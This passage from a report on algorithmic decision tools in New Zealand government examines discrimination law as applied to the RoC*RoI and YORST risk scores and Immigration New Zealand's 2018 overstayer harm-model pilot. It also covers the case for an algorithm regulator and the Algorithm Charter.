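A score might still reduce bias by leaving less to officials' discretion. Bronwyn Morrison examined this idea in a 2009 report for the Ministry of Justice and found little support for it. British efforts to limit police discretion had done little to reduce ethnic disparities in stop and search, and mandatory sentencing in South Australia had affected Aboriginal youth most. Neither measure was a predictive score, so this evidence applies only indirectly to RoC*RoI.

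### Whether age and sex would survive a legal challenge

New Zealand had no discrimination law specific to algorithms when Gavaghan and colleagues wrote, but its general discrimination law covers them. The New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 protects people from discrimination by government on the grounds listed in the Human Rights Act 1993, which include race, sex and age.

A claimant must first show that discrimination occurred. In *Ministry of Health v Atkinson* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that this requires a difference in treatment or effects between comparable people on a prohibited ground, and that the difference must impose a material disadvantage when viewed in context.

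The government can then try to justify the difference as a reasonable limit on the right, and it bears the burden of proof. Justice Tipping set out the test in *R v Hansen* (2007). The measure's purpose must be important enough to justify limiting the right. The measure must be rationally connected to that purpose, restrict the right no more than reasonably necessary, and be in proportion to the purpose.

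The original version of RoC*RoI would probably have failed this test. It gave Māori offenders higher scores than otherwise similar people, which could count against them in parole decisions. Once Corrections found that the score could be just as accurate without ethnicity, it could no longer argue that the variable was necessary.

The case for including sex is much stronger. Women are typically less likely than men with similar histories to commit another violent crime, so a formula that ignored sex could overstate women's risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Loomis*. When Loomis objected to COMPAS's use of gender, the court held that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women. Including sex does mean that a man can score higher than a woman with the same history, which could materially disadvantage him at a parole hearing.

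The court also rejected his claim that COMPAS had led to a sentence based on group data. But it required that judges be warned, among other things, that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The decision has no authority in New Zealand, and the Otago team thought it gave little guidance on what a New Zealand court would do.

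Age affects RoC*RoI through age at first conviction and time out of prison since turning 13. In an example from the New Zealand Department of Corrections, a 22-year-old who has spent five years in custody may have the same high risk as an 18-year-old who has spent one year in prison. Both have had four years out of prison since turning 13. The formula therefore does not simply penalise youth, though young people have had less time to build up years outside prison.

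Both variables would probably survive a discrimination challenge where the aim is to protect the public, because both are clearly connected to reoffending. But Corrections would need evidence of how much accuracy the score would lose without each one, as it had for ethnicity. It might also have to show that an internal formula counts as a limit "prescribed by law", as the Bill of Rights Act requires. Gavaghan and colleagues noted that New Zealand courts had decided few discrimination cases under that Act, which makes any prediction uncertain.

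Proxies raise the question of indirect discrimination, which the Human Rights Act also covers. This is conduct that in effect treats a group differently on a prohibited ground, even if it does not mention that ground. Keddell's objection could support such a claim. Corrections could reply that it cannot predict reconviction without criminal history. That is a good defence of the score as a whole, but perhaps not of every variable. If one variable widened the gap between Māori and other offenders while adding almost nothing to accuracy, Corrections would struggle to show that using it was reasonably necessary.

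An individual prisoner would find such a claim hard to prove because it requires data on whole groups. The Otago team therefore wanted continuing checks on models' results for different groups, instead of leaving enforcement to the people affected.

### YORST and the boot camp proposal

YORST, the checkbox form that police introduced in 2007 for young offenders, raises many of the same problems. An officer adds up the answers to get a risk score. The form covers the young person's own behaviour as well as their friends and family, including family violence and their living situation.

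An external review by Mossman in 2010 found that the factors on the form were reliable indicators of reoffending by young people. Gavaghan and colleagues thought the form was well suited to its original purpose of helping to manage the cases of young people at risk.

Before the 2017 election, the National Party proposed using YORST to help decide which young people to send to "boot camps". The policy would have created a "Young Serious Offender" category for young people who had committed a serious offence, scored highly on YORST, and offended after time in a youth justice or adult custodial facility.

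Public criticism soon focused on the score. YORST does not ask about ethnicity, but Māori youth are more likely to live in poor neighbourhoods and to come from families that someone has reported to the child protection agency. Critics therefore expected the camps to hold a disproportionate number of Māori. They also objected that the policy would in effect punish young people for what their friends and families had done. The score introduced this problem, since the policy's other two conditions concerned only the young person's own offending.

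In case management, an answer on the form that records violence at home can alert an officer that a child needs help, but under the boot camp policy the same answer could have helped send the child to a camp. The 2010 review could not justify this second use. It showed that the factors were associated with reoffending, but a young person's likelihood of reoffending does little to establish whether a boot camp would help them or whether sending them there would be fair.

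Gavaghan and colleagues used Brownsword's term "normative disconnection" for this kind of problem, in which someone uses a technology in a way that rule-makers did not anticipate. The boot camp proposal shows why they wanted regulators to look at a tool's risks as well as its design. They also wanted agencies to reassess a tool whenever they put it to a new use, but were unsure whether requiring this was politically realistic.

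It is unclear whether police still use YORST. The list of police tools in the Blavatnik School of Government's *New Zealand* (2026), current in June 2026, includes other simple scoring tools but not YORST. Police do not disclose everything they use, so the omission does not prove that they have dropped it.

Two of the tools on that list, SAFVR and DYRA, show how risk-based oversight can work. Police use them to assess the danger of further family violence. SAFVR uses existing police records, while DYRA uses questions that officers ask the victim at the scene. Neither uses AI, but both have a "moderate-high" risk rating under the Algorithm Charter.

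## Immigration New Zealand's scoring of overstayers and the call for a regulator

Immigration New Zealand, part of the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), began scoring overstayers before the Algorithm Charter existed. Overstayers are people who remain in the country after their visas expire, and the agency may deport any of them. In April 2018 the immigration minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, put the number of people in the country illegally at 11,000. The agency deported 564 people in 2016 and 827 in 2017, so staff had to choose whom to pursue first. They used a scheme called the harm model.

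### How the pilot came to light

On 5 April 2018 the public broadcaster RNZ revealed that the agency had been running the scheme as a pilot for 18 months. Lees-Galloway learned of it that morning, when RNZ contacted him. Alastair Murray, a compliance manager at the agency, said staff studied which past overstayers had run up hospital debts, committed crimes or made repeated visa applications, and then built a profile of the kind of overstayer the agency wanted to deport as early as it could. Someone who fitted the profile could be deported instead of prosecuted, or deported before they could apply for another visa.

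The next day the agency confirmed that the pilot had led to some "high priority" deportations, though it had not worked out how many. In RNZ's *Confirmation overstayers deported using profiling programme* (2018), the agency's assistant general manager, Peter Devoy, said nobody had briefed the minister because the pilot was mainly an operational matter. He added that immigration officers, not the model, made every deportation decision. John Edwards, the Privacy Commissioner, said he would have expected the agency to test the assumptions behind the tool thoroughly before using it. His office was already researching predictive risk models across government but had not known about this one, according to RNZ's *Privacy Commissioner wants details of immigration data analysis* (2018).

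Lees-Galloway suspended the pilot on 9 April and told officials to consult Edwards and the Human Rights Commission. RNZ's *Immigration Minister puts controversial profiling programme on hold* (2018) reports that he did not believe the agency had taken legal advice before starting the pilot. Deportations had risen by 47 percent between 2016 and 2017, but he said the agency could not identify any significant change that the pilot had caused. The agency had scrapped the scheme by 6 July.

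### What the agency said and what its documents showed

Officials' descriptions of the harm model changed within days, and documents released under the Official Information Act complicated them further.

| Date in 2018 | Source | How the scheme worked | Race or nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Murray, and RNZ's report of the pilot | It predicted people's behaviour from that of earlier overstayers | RNZ listed ethnicity among the data; Murray denied racial profiling |
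| 9 April | Lees-Galloway | Staff entered information in a spreadsheet and ranked people; it was not a predictive tool | Neither was a criterion |
| About 10 April | Immigration New Zealand | It used "demographic profiling", including age and gender | It had never considered nationality |
| 6 July | Released documents | It ranked harm that had already occurred, but the agency hoped to make it predictive | One pilot targeted Indian students |

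The accounts of the method are fairly easy to reconcile. One document, quoted in RNZ's *Immigration dumps controversial deportation analytical tool* (2018), described an "ambition" to extend the harm model to predict long-term harm from demographic facts. Murray may have been describing this plan as if it were already working, while the minister was describing the spreadsheet as it stood. The dates also fit, since the agency said it had started a "high-harm" pilot in July 2014 and used it to develop the spreadsheet in 2016, about 18 months before the story broke.

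The accounts of ethnicity are harder to reconcile. The evidence from 5 April is weaker than some critics assumed, because the broadcaster mentioned ethnicity when describing the data but did not quote Murray mentioning it. He named gender, age and visa type. The July documents are stronger evidence. They describe the pilot aimed at Indian students and a points matrix that the agency's Northern compliance team used at weekly meetings to decide which cases to pursue. The matrix assigned values to factors including the seriousness of an offence, the available evidence and "whether the suspect is Indian".

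The matrix was separate from the harm model spreadsheet, so the agency could truthfully say that the spreadsheet had no column for nationality. But it had also denied that any racial or ethnic profiling had ever taken place in its deportation work, in a statement quoted in No Right Turn's blog post *Deeply dubious* (2018). That denial is hard to reconcile with the matrix. The agency later reported that Edwards had found no racial profiling in "the analytical tool under discussion", which may not have included the matrix.

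The spreadsheet might also have singled out Indians indirectly. One of its profiles was a male student with low attendance at a private training college who was probably working unlawfully. Richard Small, an immigration lawyer, called this and a similar profile euphemisms for Indian overstayers, although Indians were only the fourth-largest group of overstayers. The separate pilot makes his reading plausible, but confirming it would require figures on who fitted each profile.

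### An untested points system

The spreadsheet added up points for a person's characteristics. Besides age and gender, the minister listed the number of visa applications, fraud in past applications and criminal activity. Alastair McClymont, another immigration lawyer, said that visa type, the number of applications and the type of employer counted most, while health debts and criminal history counted very little. If he was right, the weights did not match Murray's account of a scheme aimed at unpaid hospital bills and crime. The agency withheld parts of the spreadsheet, so outsiders could not check the full calculation.

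The weights in a points system affect whom an agency pursues first. Suppose a system gives three points each for a student visa, repeated applications and a suspect employer, but only one for a criminal conviction. A student who has applied several times and works for a suspect employer scores nine. A visitor with a conviction for assault and none of the other characteristics scores one, so the agency pursues the student first. Fitting a model to past cases would move the weight on repeated applications towards zero if they did not help to predict harm, but a points system has no such way to correct a badly guessed weight.

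Thomas Lumley, a statistician at the University of Auckland, made a similar objection when the spreadsheet came out. In *The Immigration NZ model* (2018), he found that it simply added up points, with little adjustment for importance based on expert knowledge or data. He responded to the minister's assurance that it was only a spreadsheet by writing, "That's not a defence; it's an indictment." In *Crap models and laughable claims*, Mok also called it an arbitrary points system and thought it clearly discriminated by age and gender.

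In an earlier StatsChat post, *Immigration NZ and the harm model* (2018), Lumley argued that a good statistical model could be more accountable than the judgement of individual officers. It would have to be public, use only acceptable information and be independently checked for accuracy, including for different groups. Edwards thought the pilot could prove less biased than human decisions, but said that not enough was known about it.

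One of Lumley's concerns was a feedback loop in the data. If officers already refused visas more often to people from one country, those people would tend to apply more often. A system that gave points for repeated applications would then rank them higher and bring more enforcement against them. Hospital costs are less exposed to this problem because the agency's decisions do not directly affect them.

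Some readers replied that the ranking could not be unfair because everyone on the list was already liable to deportation. Lumley answered that the same reasoning would excuse secret criteria wherever officials have discretion, including when police decide whom to prosecute. He also contrasted the harm model with the tax department's use of statistics to choose people for audit. Tax auditors look for fraud that has already happened, and the penalty does not depend on the predicted risk. The harm model, as Murray described it, would treat people differently for things they had not done.

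According to the agency's briefing note, the scheme was meant to identify overstayers likely to cause harm "or become victims of harm themselves". McClymont objected that it targeted potential victims instead of the causes of exploitation. A migrant could gain points because of an abusive employer and so face deportation sooner.

### Prediction or ranking?

The spreadsheet was a ranking system by the Otago team's definitions, because people chose the points and nobody had trained it on past cases. But in the team's article of 19 April 2018, Knott and colleagues wrote that the tool learned to predict an overstayer's likely harms and costs from a database of historical cases. That description fits Murray's account, but not the spreadsheet that the agency had released more than a week earlier. The team was right that calling something an Excel spreadsheet explains little, since Excel can run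 many algorithms. They asked which algorithm the tool ran, what data it used and how large its margin of error was.

The harm model also shows how the definition can mislead. The spreadsheet was built to rank overstayers, but its intended use depended on predicting harm. Unlike a hospital's waiting list, its ranking can be tested against later events. The ranking would look poor, for example, if people near the bottom went on to commit more crimes than those near the top. The test would be incomplete, since the agency would have deported many of those near the top, but it would still be useful.

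The minister's distinction between the two described the technique accurately, but it should not have reassured anyone. A simple tool can pose risks as serious as those of an advanced one, as Gavaghan and colleagues argued about YORST, the police screening form.

### The right to reasons and its limits in immigration

In the Otago Daily Times article *Call for transparency in immigration rulings*, Gavaghan warned that people could not easily challenge a decision if a system gave no explanation for it. He pointed out that nobody can question a black box as a witness. A points system is technically not a black box, since anyone with the spreadsheet can follow the calculation, but overstayers could not do so because they did not know the system existed.

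Section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982 lets a person ask a department for a written statement of the reasons for a decision or recommendation about them. The statement must give the department's findings on important facts and, with a few exceptions, refer to the information behind them. In *Re Vixen Digital Limited* (2003), the High Court held that when Parliament requires reasons, they must make sense to the people with an interest in the decision and let a reviewing body understand how the decision-maker reached the conclusion. Liddicoat and colleagues noted in 2019 that no court had yet applied section 23 to an algorithm, but they saw little reason why it should not apply.

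The Privacy Act 1993, then in force, offered another route. A doctor named Naidu asked the Australasian College of Surgeons for the information it held about his application to a training course. The college sent a sheet of coded scores without giving the maximum possible scores or saying whether it had weighted them. In 2018 the Human Rights Review Tribunal ordered the college to supply the "key" needed to understand the scores. An overstayer with a score of nine would need the same kind of key to understand what the number meant.

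However, immigration law removes much of this protection. The Immigration Act 2009 leaves some decisions to the official's "absolute discretion", including whether to grant an overstayer a visa as a special case under section 61. For those decisions, officials need not give reasons and section 23 of the Official Information Act does not apply. Small also complained that officers were not recording the facts behind their decisions, although the government had promised they would when it introduced an exemption from the Privacy Act.

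Discrimination complaints face a similar barrier. Section 392 of the Immigration Act recognises that immigration matters inherently involve treating people differently because of personal characteristics, and it bars Human Rights Act complaints about the content or application of immigration law. An internal list of whom to deport first would probably count as applying that law. The Bill of Rights Act still prohibits discrimination by government, but an overstayer would normally have to seek judicial review to rely on it. The people affected by the pilot therefore had no simple way to test Lees-Galloway's claim that it did not breach the Human Rights Act.

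Even a full right to reasons might have achieved little. An officer could truthfully tell a person that they faced deportation because their visa had expired, without explaining why the agency chose them ahead of thousands of others. Devoy's assurance that people kept their appeal rights has the same weakness, because an appeal against deportation is not a review of the order in which the agency pursues people.

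### Why the team wanted a regulator

The Otago researchers valued individual rights but did not think they were enough. Many people do not know that an algorithm has affected them, and those who do may lack the time, money or expertise to object. Someone who succeeds will usually learn only about their own case and will not get the "wide angle" view needed to compare groups.

Under the harm model, for example, an Indian overstayer could not have discovered from their own file that a compliance team gave weight to being Indian. The public learned of it because journalists obtained internal documents. Others had to make their own enquiries. In *Total number of deportations processed using the high-harm pilot model*, Fayomi (2018) asked for the criteria, the number of deportations and the deportees' countries of origin, and MBIE sent a letter and a copy of the spreadsheet. In Scoop's *Time to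 consider a regulatory body on AI* (2018), Gavaghan complained that public information about these systems came mainly from media "exposés".

The team had proposed an oversight agency in April 2018, and described its possible work in more detail in the 2019 report. A department that wanted a new algorithm, or a new use for an old one, would first assess it internally. The team modelled this step on a questionnaire about privacy, human rights and ethics that the Ministry of Social Development had developed with the philosopher Tim Dare. The department would then send the regulator a report with an accuracy rating. If the regulator found no new risks, or thought the department was managing them well, the project could go ahead. Otherwise it could demand more information, impose conditions or, in rare cases, refuse permission.

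The regulator would also write guidelines on good practice and keep a register of the algorithms in use. Departments would reassess their tools and report to it every one or three years, so it could track their effects. It would publish an annual report listing each tool's inputs and outputs, except where this would help people game the system. Gavaghan and colleagues preferred a regulator with real powers, but thought even an advisory one would be useful. They wanted its members to include someone who could speak for Māori experience of algorithmic decisions.

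The Otago team responded to two arguments against a new regulator. A House of Lords committee had concluded that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors, and the legal scholar Chris Reed thought that regulation had to wait until the risks of AI were better known. The team replied that the main risks of government predictive models were already clear. It also argued that if responsibility stayed with the existing bodies, a department would have to deal with several of them, and none was likely to have the technical skill or spare staff to check a model. The team was open to giving the job to an existing organisation if it received more resources.

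The proposed regulator's scope was a more serious problem. The 2018 article referred to predictive tools, and the 2019 proposal described a register of predictive algorithms. Immigration New Zealand could have kept the harm model off such a register by arguing, as the minister had, that it was only a spreadsheet. The team's other principle, that rules should sometimes depend on the harm a tool can do, would have prevented this, but they did not include it in the register's wording.

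### What the government did instead

The government relied on guidance and voluntary commitments. In 2018 the Privacy Commissioner and the Government Chief Data Steward issued six principles for using data and analytics. Under these principles, agencies should deliver a clear public benefit, use suitable data, focus on people, be transparent, understand the limits of their methods and keep human oversight. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Data Analytics Forum Panel presentation* (2018), given that July, described the principles as a first step towards detailed guidelines.

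Stats NZ launched the Algorithm Charter in July 2020. Agencies that sign it promise to explain in plain English how algorithms inform their decisions, manage bias, consider Māori perspectives and give people a way to challenge decisions. They judge how likely a tool is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be, and apply the commitments most strictly where the risk is high. Because the charter relies on this assessment rather than a technical definition of an algorithm, it could cover a points system like the harm model. In that respect it is better than the team's proposed register, but the agencies rate their own tools, and no regulator can stop them from using one.

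In 2025 the government published a framework for AI in the public service and a national AI strategy. The strategy took a light-touch approach, relying on existing laws instead of a separate AI act, and concentrated on encouraging businesses to adopt AI. The government's survey of AI use across agencies is the closest thing to the annual report the team wanted, but it would probably not cover a spreadsheet of hand-chosen points. In March 2026, a paper co-written by Knott described unified guidance as the main opportunity. That is a more modest aim than a regulator that could refuse permission, although guidelines were among the functions the team had proposed.

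After the harm model was scrapped, Immigration New Zealand still had to choose whom to deport first. MBIE's *Independent review Immigration NZ compliance function deportation and detention activities*, which followed news reports about two deportation cases, includes a list of removal priorities. Immigration New Zealand (2025) used a new method to estimate that about 20,980 overstayers were in the country on 1 July 2025. It is unclear whether the agency now uses any automated score to decide which of them to pursue.
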